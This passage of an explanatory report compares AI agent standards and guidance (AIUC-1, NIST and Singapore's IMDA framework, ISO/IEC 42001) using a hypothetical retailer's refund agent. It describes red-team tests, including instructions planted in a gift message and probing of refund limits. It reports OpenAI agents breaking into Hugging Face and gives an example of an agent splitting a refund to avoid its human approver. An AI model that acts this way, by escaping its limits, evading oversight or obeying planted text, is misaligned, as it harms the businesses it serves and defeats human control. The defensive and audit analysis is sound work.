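D003.1 combines two checks. Authorisation determines whether the agent can use a tool at all, so a call to a tool that changes delivery addresses fails this check. Validation covers the details of the call, so a $450 refund on the $45 kettle fails even though the refund tool is approved. The $190 refund for the headphones passes both checks in the table because the order is real, the amount is right and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. To stop it, the retailer needs another rule requiring that the warehouse has scanned a returned parcel. D003 leaves such rules to the company. An auditor will look for this one only if the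 company's list of risks or the auditor's own knowledge of refund fraud suggests it.

The wording of D003.2 matters more than it may seem. The standard's text calls for "rate limits and transaction caps", but AIUC describes the same item in its hypothetical case as "rate or transaction limits". A company that reads it as "or" could set a $200 cap and no rate limit, which would leave it open to repeated small refunds. With both, the retailer can work out the most it could lose before someone intervenes:

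L ≤ c × r × t

Here c is the cap on one refund, r the number of refunds the payment service allows per hour across all customers, and t the hours until someone notices and stops the agent. With a cap of $200, 30 refunds an hour and an attack that runs for eight hours overnight, the loss could reach $48,000. If the retailer cuts the rate to five an hour, the maximum loss falls to $8,000, though honest customers may have to wait on a busy night. AIUC suggests that financial institutions track similar quantities, namely the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions and the time it takes to detect, contain or reverse an error. AIUC-1 sets no figure for any of them, so even a very generous cap would count.

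Under D003.3, the company tracks all tool calls and watches for attempts to exceed the agent's scope. Rejected calls deserve as much attention as successful ones. For example, a series of refused refund requests for $260, $230 and $205 from one account suggests that someone is trying to find the refund limit.

The retailer's human approver falls under D003.4 and is therefore optional. If the retailer removed the approver and had the payment service reject every refund above $200, customers with a broken $600 television would have to telephone, but the agent would be no more dangerous. If it instead removed the approver and raised the automatic cap to $2,000, it would still meet all three "shoulds", because it would have a list of tools, a cap and a log. The auditor might well object, but little in D003 would support the objection.

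D004 requires the company to appoint qualified outsiders to test tool calls. AIUC says the testers attempt unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the intended scope. A test of one forbidden refund at the retailer might run as follows.

1. The tester reads the returns policy and the list of risks, and picks a refund that the policy forbids, such as one for headphones that the customer has kept.
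2. Using a test account, the tester buys the headphones and asks for the money back without returning them. Further attempts vary the wording, claim that a manager has agreed, or plant the request in the gift message.
3. After each attempt the tester checks the payment service's records as well as the agent's reply. An agent can apologise and refuse after it has already sent the refund, or promise money that the payment service has blocked.
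4. The tester reports the method and the findings. The retailer assigns the fixes and their deadlines, and the tester tries the same refunds again.

An attempt can end with the model refusing, with the model requesting a refund that the payment service rejects, or with the refund being paid. The retailer loses no money when a request is blocked, but the request shows that the customer steered the model and that only the payment service's check stopped the refund. A useful report counts blocked requests separately, because the retailer may later loosen that check without realising that it was preventing these refunds. According to myctrl.tools, the report has to include the risks tested, the method, the findings and a record of improvements with timelines. Neither its copy of the entry nor the July text of D004 contains a pass mark, so the parties have to agree on what counts as a failure.

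### Attack tests and approval of changes

B001 requires a programme of adversarial tests, run at least every quarter. Examples include red-teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and simulated malicious tool calls. The company also keeps a list of attack types, stores the results securely and gives each fix an owner and a deadline.

B001 overlaps with D004, and the gift-message attack could appear under either. B001 starts from an attacker's methods, while D004 starts from the forbidden result and so also covers mistakes that nobody provoked. For example, a D004 tester can ask an honest but confusing question about a parcel returned one day late and see whether the agent breaks the policy by refunding it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to want both, since no attacker had planted anything there.

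B001 is less precise than D004 about who runs the tests. Its title is "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", but the requirement and its four "shoulds" never mention a third party. D004 specifies qualified third-party assessors and records of their independence. AIUC counts B001 among the external evaluations in its submission, so AIUC seems to follow the title in practice. But a company that read only the body of the requirement could conclude that its own staff may run the tests.

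E004 requires the company to define which changes to the system need approval and to name a person who approves each kind. It lists the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, added or removed guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% rise or fall in performance on tests. C002 requires tests before deployment only for changes that need formal review or approval, so a change that falls outside E004 can reach customers without any test under C002.

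E004's list omits tools, credentials and transaction limits. If the retailer raises the refund cap from $200 to $2,000, the model, prompt and guardrails may all stay the same, and the agent will score the same on a test of how well it answers customers. The change is still dangerous, because a single wrong refund could now lose the retailer up to ten times as much. An auditor could argue that a cap is a guardrail, but the company shouldn't have to rely on that argument. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a better list of examples of material changes, which includes tools, permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds. AIUC could use the same list in E004.

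The 10% threshold is only an example, and a poor one for rare, costly errors. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of forbidden refunds, and after a model update it refuses 90%. Its score has fallen by nine percentage points, or about 9.1% of the old score, so the drop is below 10% by either measure. But the share of forbidden refunds it grants has risen tenfold, from 1% to 10%, which a threshold on the error rate would have caught.

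### How the standard changed during 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The first update of 2026 added controls for voice agents. One such control, under E016 in the July text, is an audio notice telling callers that they are dealing with AI. The first 2026 update also merged two requirements into others, so the accountability domain has only fifteen active requirements although its numbering runs to E017. *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry by the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow, lists 49 requirements in the January version.

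The second update, on April 15, covered connections between agents and other software. *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, by CraftedTrust, which sells trust tools for agents, reports that the update changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, including some on approved MCP servers, authentication between agents, logs of MCP tool calls and verifiable agent identities. The update also made monitoring of third parties' access to the system mandatory (E009), because new MCP servers and outside agents can appear while an agent is running, after any supplier questionnaire is complete.

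Some titles changed as well. In January, LatticeFlow listed A003 as a limit on the agent's data "collection", B008 as protection for the "model deployment environment" and E015 as a log of "model activity". By July, A003 limited data "access", and the other two referred to the AI system. The new titles fit agents better. For example, an agent can leak a customer's address by reading it once and passing it on, without collecting it.

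The July release added two requirements aimed at coding agents, bringing the total to 51. A008 aims to prevent leaks of credentials and other secrets. Its recommended ("should") measures include scanning what users paste in for passwords and access keys, keeping keys out of generated code, and storing them securely. B010 requires safeguards that steer generated code towards safe patterns, such as database queries that keep commands separate from values, and away from risky dependencies, for example by checking that a suggested software package exists. Lovable (2026), whose agent builds software from plain-language requests, announced on July 22, one week after the release, that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate.

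A008 is useful beyond coding. One of its examples is fetching a credential only when a tool is called, instead of keeping it in the text the model reads. If the retailer handles its payment key this way, no customer can persuade the model to reveal the key, because the model never receives it.

Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks within months, but it also makes "AIUC-1 certified" an incomplete description unless the release is named. A company assessed against the January text, for example, did not have to meet A008. Control numbers can also change. In April, CraftedTrust listed authentication and encrypted transport as B008.2 and B008.3, while in July AIUC listed them as B008.1 and B008.2. A contract that cites a control by number should therefore cite the release too.

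Some of the examples are out of date. B001 refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks on AI, although AIUC's own submission lists the 2025 edition among its sources. B008 mentions OAuth 2.0, while CraftedTrust notes that the MCP specification calls for 2.1. Little harm is likely, because a competent security team will use the newer versions anyway.

### What the text leaves to the company

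Several safeguards that readers might expect in a standard for agents are "mays" or belong to optional requirements. Unique identities, sandboxes and human approval of sensitive actions are "mays". The ability to pause or stop a running agent appears in C009, which is optional, though the mandatory requirements for failure plans list the ability to freeze the system as an example. For trade secrets (A004), the only "should" is to give users guidance on what not to enter, and software that detects confidential information in the agent's output is a "may".

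Short descriptions of AIUC-1 tend to omit these distinctions. CraftedTrust writes that agents "need verifiable identities and scoped permissions". Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an explainer from the first audit firm authorised to assess against the standard, includes human review of flagged outputs in its outline of the safety domain. But C007, which covers such flagging, is optional, and the review procedure is only a supplement to it. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* lists sandboxed execution among the areas the requirements cover. The standard does contain all these safeguards, but a buyer who relies on such a description could assume that every certified agent has them.

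There is a good case for this flexibility, because controls should fit the agent's risk and agents differ widely. An agent that only looks up delivery times has no sensitive actions for a person to approve. A sandbox matters much more for an agent that writes and runs its own code than for the refund agent, which can only fill in two kinds of request. Human approval also becomes less reliable as requests increase, because a worker who sees 400 a day will stop reading them. In its advice to regulators, AIUC recommends controls in proportion to the risk of an action, and lists human approval as one option alongside approval by two people, limits on value and automated monitoring.

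The weakness is that the company seeking the certificate makes most of these choices. AIUC could set a minimum and still keep the flexibility by changing some "mays" to "shoulds" under certain conditions. For example, human approval could become a "should" for agents that can make irreversible payments above a certain value, and a sandbox could become a "should" for any agent that runs code. The standard already does something similar, since AIUC decides which requirements apply partly based on what the agent can do.

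Flexibility is harder to justify for identity. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that grants goodwill credits, and both agents use the same login to the payment service. If $5,000 goes missing, the payment service's log will record the login but not which agent used it, and the retailer can't withdraw one agent's access without stopping the other. Giving each agent a separate login would cost little and solve most of this, even without cryptography. AIUC lists a "unique, attributable identity" first among the outcomes it recommends to financial regulators for every agent under assessment. That recommendation concerns banks and insurers, so it doesn't strictly contradict the standard, but a retailer's agent that sends money to customers raises the same problem.

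The two requirements in the society domain have a different gap. F001 covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and F002 covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The only "should" in each is to provide the results of the model developer's own tests. Detecting and blocking such misuse in the company's own product is a "may". This is sensible for the retailer. Unlike the developer, it has no laboratory to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, and its refund agent adds little to what anyone could get from the model directly.

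Relying on the developer's results is less sensible for an agent with powerful tools. Those results describe the model under the developer's conditions, which a company changes when it lets the model run code or scan networks. AIUC's argument against assessing the model alone also applies here, so a coding agent should have to pass its own misuse test under F001.

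## What do NIST, Singapore and industry bodies recommend for agents?

US agencies, Singapore's government and several industry bodies have published voluntary advice on agents. It can help a company prepare for AIUC-1 certification, which leaves many choices to the company. On some points, such as giving every agent its own identity, the advice is stricter than AIUC-1.

### NIST's agent programme

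NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI says it wants companies to adopt agents with confidence. It also wants agents to act securely for their users and work smoothly with other systems.

NIST's initiative has three lines of work. First, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry groups to build on. Second, it works with developers to remove obstacles to shared agent protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds work to secure open-source software, including those protocols. The third is research into how agents prove their identity and how to test their security.

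CAISI began with a request for information on agent security, which closed on March 9. Comments on a concept paper about agent identity closed on April 2. The launch page also invited companies to sign up for listening sessions in their sectors, but it included no settings or tests that a retailer could apply to a refund agent.

NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* cites an executive order of September 29, 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI now appears in federal documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In these documents, "SI agent" means any AI agent, whatever its abilities.

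### The October 2026 practices for rogue agents

Three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued advice on agents that exceed their authority. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models.

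The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although NIST, NSA and CISA add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Its definitions are also useful for a refund agent with two tools, though such an agent is much simpler than those the guidance addresses.

They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If the refund agent receives a valid claim for $600 and splits it into four refunds of $150 to avoid waiting for the approver, that is a control incident, because nobody told it to split the claim. If the payment service blocks the second refund because of a per-order limit, the team might instead record a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

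The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. If a customer had talked the agent into splitting the refund, the loss would be the same, but the agencies wouldn't class it as a control incident. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but staff who see four $150 refunds can't tell which kind of failure occurred until they investigate, so the first response has to work for both.

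The preparation advice is the most concrete. The agencies recommend that organisations:

- limit each agent's access to what its task needs, and state the limits of the task in its instructions;
- restrict network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and route connections through a monitored gateway;
- use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, and confine communication between agents to intended channels;
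- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly;
- rehearse incidents, and work with independent outside auditors and evaluators.

They also advise organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weak settings. Most business software doesn't require such a strong assumption, but it is justified for agents because some at OpenAI set up their own message board.

The rest of the list covers monitoring, checks on the monitors, evidence, shutdown, stronger containment before a restart, and reports to affected parties, the government and the public. Some of the groundwork is unfinished. For example, the agencies tell organisations to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could give the same incident very different scores.

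In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do include a channel for outsiders to report incidents and coordination with affected parties, but both are tasks for the organisation that runs the agent. A company in Hugging Face's position would need its own plan for detecting and stopping someone else's agents.

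### How an overlay would adapt a control to an agent

NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, to AI. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies use it voluntarily. The catalogue covers information systems in general, so it has detailed controls on access and logs but none written for agents.

An overlay fills in such details for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an email notice, defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance that results from tailoring a baseline, which is a standard starting set of controls. NIST can tailor a baseline by adding or removing controls, filling in blanks such as how often a review takes place, and explaining what a control means for that kind of system.

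AC-6, the control on least privilege, shows how this could work. The right-hand column below is an illustration for the refund agent, not NIST's text.

| Part of the control | In SP 800-53 | Adapted to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access that their assigned tasks need | The agent can read the logged-in customer's orders and request refunds to the original card |
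| Enhancement 7 | The organisation reviews privileges at an interval it chooses | The retailer reviews them every three months and whenever it adds a tool |
| Enhancement 9 | The system logs the use of privileged functions | The payment service logs each refund under the agent's own identity |
| Supplementary guidance | Explains how to apply the control | Limits belong in the database and payment service, because the model may ignore its prompt |

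AC-6 already covers processes that act for users, so it applies to agents as written. It doesn't specify whom an agent acts for, but an overlay could. If the refund agent acts for the customer, it should see only that customer's orders. If it acts for the support team, an auditor might accept access to every order, since support staff have it too.

Some companies already use AC-6 in this way. An automatically generated security bulletin from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advises companies to list their agents and flag any whose power to write, delete or gain further permissions exceeds a documented need. This advice is sensible, but it does not show what NIST will eventually require.

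NIST plans separate use cases for single agents and for systems of several agents. According to DHInsights, the first covers tools such as coding assistants and workplace copilots, and the second covers agents that coordinate on complex workflows. ExecutiveGov cites an example from the concept paper of a copilot that might only create calendar entries. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they may do little about an agent that uses its permissions properly but misunderstands a returns policy.

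The agent overlays are still some way from publication. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST's outline *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June. It put both agent use cases in the last of five volumes, and NIST expected to finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, the NIST project page still listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications.

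A company that can't wait could use the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation. The guide explains how version 8.1 of CIS's security controls applies to an agent's planning, tool calls and multi-step work. Companies that already follow those controls would have the least to change.

### Limits set before launch

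Singapore's framework is more practical for a company about to deploy an agent. The digital development ministry (MDDI) announced it on January 22 in a press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calling it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA divides its advice into four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users. The May revision added company case studies, which show how the advice works in practice better than the general text does.

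IMDA first asks whether a task suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. The company then estimates the harm from a mistake, which is greater if the agent handles sensitive data, changes records or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It also estimates how likely a mistake is, which depends on the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity and the agent's exposure to outside systems. The refund agent has a narrow task, but it pays out money and reads text from strangers.

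Dayos, an automation company, applied this kind of assessment to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone, and a reviewer later audits a sample.
- For about 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides.
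- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The method is easy to copy, but scoring actions requires care. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers every action in that group reversible, but withdrawing access the next day doesn't retrieve a file that someone has already copied. The retailer could make a similar mistake by assuming it can always recover a wrong refund.

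IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing these limits in the system instead of the prompt. Not all its case studies follow this advice. Stability Solutions gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams. The company restricts its one public-facing agent, which has a separate memory and receives messages only after employees have vetted them. However, the internal agents choose what information goes into that memory, so a mistake by one of them could still expose a secret.

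The framework's recommendations on identity are among its stricter ones. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and that a named person, department or supervising agent be responsible for the agent. It also recommends a central register of all agents, partly so that the company can remove those it no longer needs. AIUC-1 makes a verifiable identity optional, listing it as a "may".

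IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This works well for the order database, because a customer who can't see a stranger's orders shouldn't be able to see them through the agent. It can't apply literally to the payment service, because customers have no authority to issue refunds and the agent acts for the retailer. IMDA's advice to record the capacity in which an agent acts helps distinguish the two cases.

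Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) takes a similar approach. Zero trust means verifying every request and assuming that an attacker may already be inside the system. Anthropic recommends giving agents cryptographic identities, granting them permissions for one task at a time, and protecting their memory against planted information. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), the guide sorts controls into three levels: a minimum, one for large companies, and one for the most dangerous settings.

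NHIMG's *Anthropic's zero trust guide shows AI agent security baselines rising*, which relies on Pomerium's analysis, includes cryptographic identity and short-lived access tokens in the new baseline. A token that expires after five minutes is much less useful to a thief than a key that works until somebody cancels it. Neither measure would stop the headphones fraud, because the agent's credentials in that case are genuine.

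Anthropic sells models and agents, so it benefits if companies believe they can deploy agents safely. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical essay, calls the guide "a commercial" and objects that it names no authors or sources. The objection about sources is fair, since readers can't check why the guide puts a control at one level and not another. But IMDA, which doesn't sell agents, recommends much the same identities and narrow permissions.

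### Human approval and responsibility

Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, writes that companies with agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval before high-impact actions, activity logs or role-based access. Role-based access can easily be too broad. If the retailer gives the refund agent the "customer service" role, the agent can do everything a support worker can do, including changing delivery addresses.

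IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and counts payments as irreversible. A strict reading would require a person to approve every refund the retailer makes. But IMDA's scale of autonomy also lets companies require approval only above a set amount, so a $200 threshold is compatible with the framework. The retailer still has to justify the figure, for example from its average losses on wrong refunds.

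IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, and suggests a written justification for dangerous actions. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, requires different levels of approval for different actions. It can read files freely, but it needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command within a project, but the assistant may have to ask again if a later command looks suspicious. A check like this could have helped with the Cursor flaw, in which attackers ran harmful code through commands on an approved list.

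To detect approvers who have stopped reading requests, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is weak evidence on its own, because it may mean either that they approve everything or that the agent is usually right. If the retailer's approver rejects two of 400 requests in a month, and a separate review finds that 12 of the 400 (3%) broke the returns policy, the approver missed at least ten.

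Others share responsibility with the approver. IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, and security staff set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system. If a supplier provides the agent, the contract should cover security and data protection, and the company should ask for features such as separate identities and logs of tool calls. A retailer whose supplier can't provide these features could choose another supplier or deny the agent access to customers' addresses.

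IMDA distinguishes between people who deal with an agent and employees who work with one. Customers should know they are talking to an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees also need training in common failures, and enough practice to do the work themselves when the agent is unavailable. IMDA suggests that companies may ask users to double-check what an agent tells them. That is reasonable for an employee who knows the subject, but a customer has few ways to check an agent's statement about a refund.

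### Monitoring and changes

IMDA recommends setting alerts for events such as repeated tool calls or attempts at unauthorised access, and deciding how to respond to each one. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it. In the overnight attack that could cost the retailer $48,000, an alert that halts the agent after ten minutes would limit the loss to $1,000.

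The Anthropic guide also calls for defences that work as fast as automated attackers. It warns that some attacks succeed through persistence, so a system that judges each request separately may miss them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing and securing the monitors themselves. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but a monitoring agent that reads the same gift message may be misled by the same instruction.

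Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, limited its risk by introducing agents gradually. In October 2025, it gave its own employees two coding assistants, which had no access to MCP servers and were only for less sensitive systems. During that phase, it built central logs and a list of approved MCP servers, then began extending access to other agencies. The retailer could start the same way, with refunds of up to $20.

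Changes made after launch can undo the precautions taken before it. IMDA lists changes to tools among the triggers for a review and says that greater autonomy may need a full review, whereas AIUC-1's list of changes that need approval omits tools and transaction limits. IMDA is less careful about prompts. It gives prompt refinements as an example of a minor change, even though a one-line edit could remove the instruction to hand difficult cases to a person. AIUC-1 is better here because it requires approval for material changes to the main prompt.

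### When several agents work together

Companies often divide work between agents so that each needs fewer permissions, but this causes failures of its own. In one of IMDA's examples, which is close to the retailer's case, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. Both agents do their jobs, but some customers are promised refunds that they don't receive. The retailer could prevent this by letting the support agent confirm a refund only after the payment service has accepted it.

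IMDA also warns that agents may misunderstand one another or appear to collude, as when different companies' pricing agents settle on higher prices. It recommends using a fixed format for messages instead of free text, limiting shared memory, and testing agents both separately and together. NIST, NSA and CISA are more concerned with agents that coordinate without permission, so they recommend restricting the channels between agents. A fixed format helps with both problems because a message that can contain only an order number and an amount cannot carry a planted instruction or an invitation to join an attack.

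By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD lets an agent built into a supplier's software act only within that supplier's products, because the agent may not have been tested elsewhere. This restriction is somewhat less convenient, but it is much easier to check than a promise that two suppliers' agents will cooperate safely.

### Which recommendations could an auditor check?

The US agencies and IMDA broadly agree on narrow permissions and quick shutdown. They differ most on human approval, which is central to IMDA's framework. The technical controls that NIST, NSA and CISA list under preparation rely on containment and automatic enforcement, and none requires a person to approve individual actions. This approach suits agents that work for long periods with little supervision.

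| Subject | NIST, NSA and CISA | IMDA | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the task needs | Minimum tools and data, usually for a limited time | Compare permissions with the task and attempt a forbidden call |
| Human approval | Automatic enforcement of a control policy | Approval at important checkpoints | Try to get past a checkpoint, though the company decides where to put them |
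| Monitoring | Watch for unexpected activity and test the monitors | Alerts with a planned response to each | Trigger an alert and time the response, though neither text sets a maximum |
| Several agents | Communication only through intended channels | Fixed message formats and little shared memory | Send a message outside the permitted channel or format |

Few of these recommendations would work as audit criteria without editing. IMDA mostly writes that organisations "should consider" a measure, which lets a company consider the measure and reject it. The US agencies add "where possible" to their advice on network lists. The recommendations to give every agent a unique identity and to refuse by default when no approver is available come closest, because an auditor can test either one and get a clear answer. To test the second, the auditor would disconnect the approver, request a $600 refund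 and check whether any money moves.

Checklists are easier to audit. ISACA is a professional association whose members include many IT auditors. Its *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026) combines a set of controls with a secure-by-default checklist and a guide to classifying and handling data. "Secure by default" means that restrictive settings apply until somebody deliberately loosens them, so an auditor can install the refund agent without changing any settings and see which tools work. Data classification could also settle how much of an order record is relevant to a refund, which AIUC-1 leaves open. If the retailer classifies each field separately and marks gift messages as untrusted text that the agent doesn't need, the auditor only has to check whether the order search still returns them.

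## How do agent standards differ from general AI management standards?

AIUC-1 and the guidance for agents focus on what an agent can do, while ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for AI management, focuses on the organisation. The ISO standard covers every kind of AI, from sales forecasts to agents that pay out money, and its auditors examine how a company makes decisions about these systems. The retailer could therefore be certified without any outsider testing whether its refund agent can be tricked.

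### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes that direct an organisation's use of AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles in ISO's other management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of those standards can therefore adapt its existing internal audits and management reviews.

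| Clause | What the company must do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role with respect to its AI systems, and set the scope | It records that it uses a rented model, and puts the refund agent in scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The head of customer service answers for the agent |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | It estimates losses from wrong refunds and sets the $200 limit |
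| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | The approver learns to recognise refund fraud |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | It assesses a new tool before the agent can use it |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and report to top managers | Someone from another team checks that staff really review the logs |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | After a fraud, it adds a check for a returned parcel |

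The most important decisions come under clause 6. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who both work for the audit firm Schellman, write in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that companies should begin with an impact assessment and use it to decide which risks to examine. For the refund agent, the whole sequence could run as follows.

1. The retailer works out how the agent could affect individuals, groups and society, through foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, the agent could refuse an honest customer or give a stranger someone's address.
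2. It estimates the consequences of each risk and, where it can, the likelihood. It then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.
3. It chooses controls, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A of the standard to check that it has left out nothing necessary.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.
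5. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, covering policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for outsiders, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists the title of every control and matches the controls to a Singaporean testing framework. The life cycle group matters most for the refund agent because it includes verification and validation (A.6.2.4), operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) and event logs (A.6.2.8). No title mentions tool calls, permissions or prompt injection. Annex B explains how to implement the controls, but the company only has to consider this guidance and does not have to follow it.

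The statement of applicability is the most useful document for an outsider who wants to know what the management system covers. The retailer might exclude the control on data preparation (A.7.6) because it trains no models, and the auditor would judge whether that reason holds. According to Manimbo and Sigman, most controls apply to every organisation to some extent, but users, providers and developers of AI share the work differently. The retailer can leave much of the development to the company it rents the model from, but only the retailer can set the refund limit.

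ISO 42001 certification begins with a two-stage audit. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, stage 1 checks whether the company's documents are ready, and stage 2 checks whether the company follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with a yearly surveillance audit that takes about a third as long as the original audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. These shorter audits focus on clauses 8 to 10 and examine only a sample of the Annex A controls, according to another article on the Cloud Security Alliance site. Renewing the certificate requires a full audit.

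Sampling can leave a control unexamined for a long time. If an auditor picked 12 of the 38 controls at random in each of the two surveillance years, they would have about a 47% chance of missing the control on event logs both times ((26/38)²). Auditors choose controls by judgement, not at random, so they should miss important ones less often. Internal audits can also cover the controls that the auditor skips, provided the people who run them know what an agent's log should contain.

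### The NIST framework and the AI Controls Matrix

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, responsibilities and the amount of risk that the organisation will tolerate.
- Map: describe the system, its setting and the people it could affect.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

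In mapping the refund agent's risks, the retailer would find that strangers can write text the agent reads, and it would then measure how often such text produces a refund. The framework is voluntary and has no certificate, so nobody outside the retailer checks whether it mapped or measured these risks.

Much of the NIST framework matches ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's crosswalk to the final draft of the ISO standard pairs "Govern 1.3", on deciding how much risk management is necessary, with the clauses on risk assessment and treatment. It pairs "Govern 1.5", on monitoring and periodic review, with the parts of clause 8 that require the company to repeat its assessments. A company that has worked through one document therefore has a good start on the other. Neither pairing involves a specific safeguard that a tester could try to break.

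The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes a more detailed catalogue of AI controls, the AI Controls Matrix, and bases its STAR for AI assurance programme on it. Manimbo and Sigman explain that a company can reach the programme's second level by combining an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a CSA questionnaire and a scoring step. They describe the ISO standard as the foundation for governance and the CSA programme as adding technical depth.

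The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* compares the alliance's AI Controls Matrix with AIUC-1 to find gaps and overlaps. It is meant to help companies with AIUC-1 certificates meet the matrix's requirements, which implies that the certificate alone doesn't satisfy all of them.

### The four documents compared

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AI Controls Matrix, with STAR for AI |
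|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | One identified agentic system | The management system, for the AI within its scope | Whatever the organisation chooses to review | An organisation's AI security and governance controls |
| How specific the requirements are | 51 requirements with listed safeguards, some of them optional | Required processes, plus 38 reference controls to select from | Broad outcomes | Detailed controls |
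| Does an outsider test behaviour? | Yes | Not required; the auditor can review the company's own tests | No | Not through the questionnaire |
| How often evidence is renewed | Tests every quarter and a reassessment every year | An audit every year and a full one every three years | The organisation decides | Yearly audits for the ISO certificate |
| Who recognises the auditor? | AIUC | Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the US | There is no auditor | Accreditation bodies for the ISO certificate; CSA runs its own programme |

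The third row shows the biggest difference, though it is easy to overstate. Sensiba writes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. This is true of the certification audit. But a company that takes the standard's control on verification and validation seriously could attack its own agent every week and learn more than it would from a quarterly test. A buyer can't tell from the ISO certificate alone whether the company does this.

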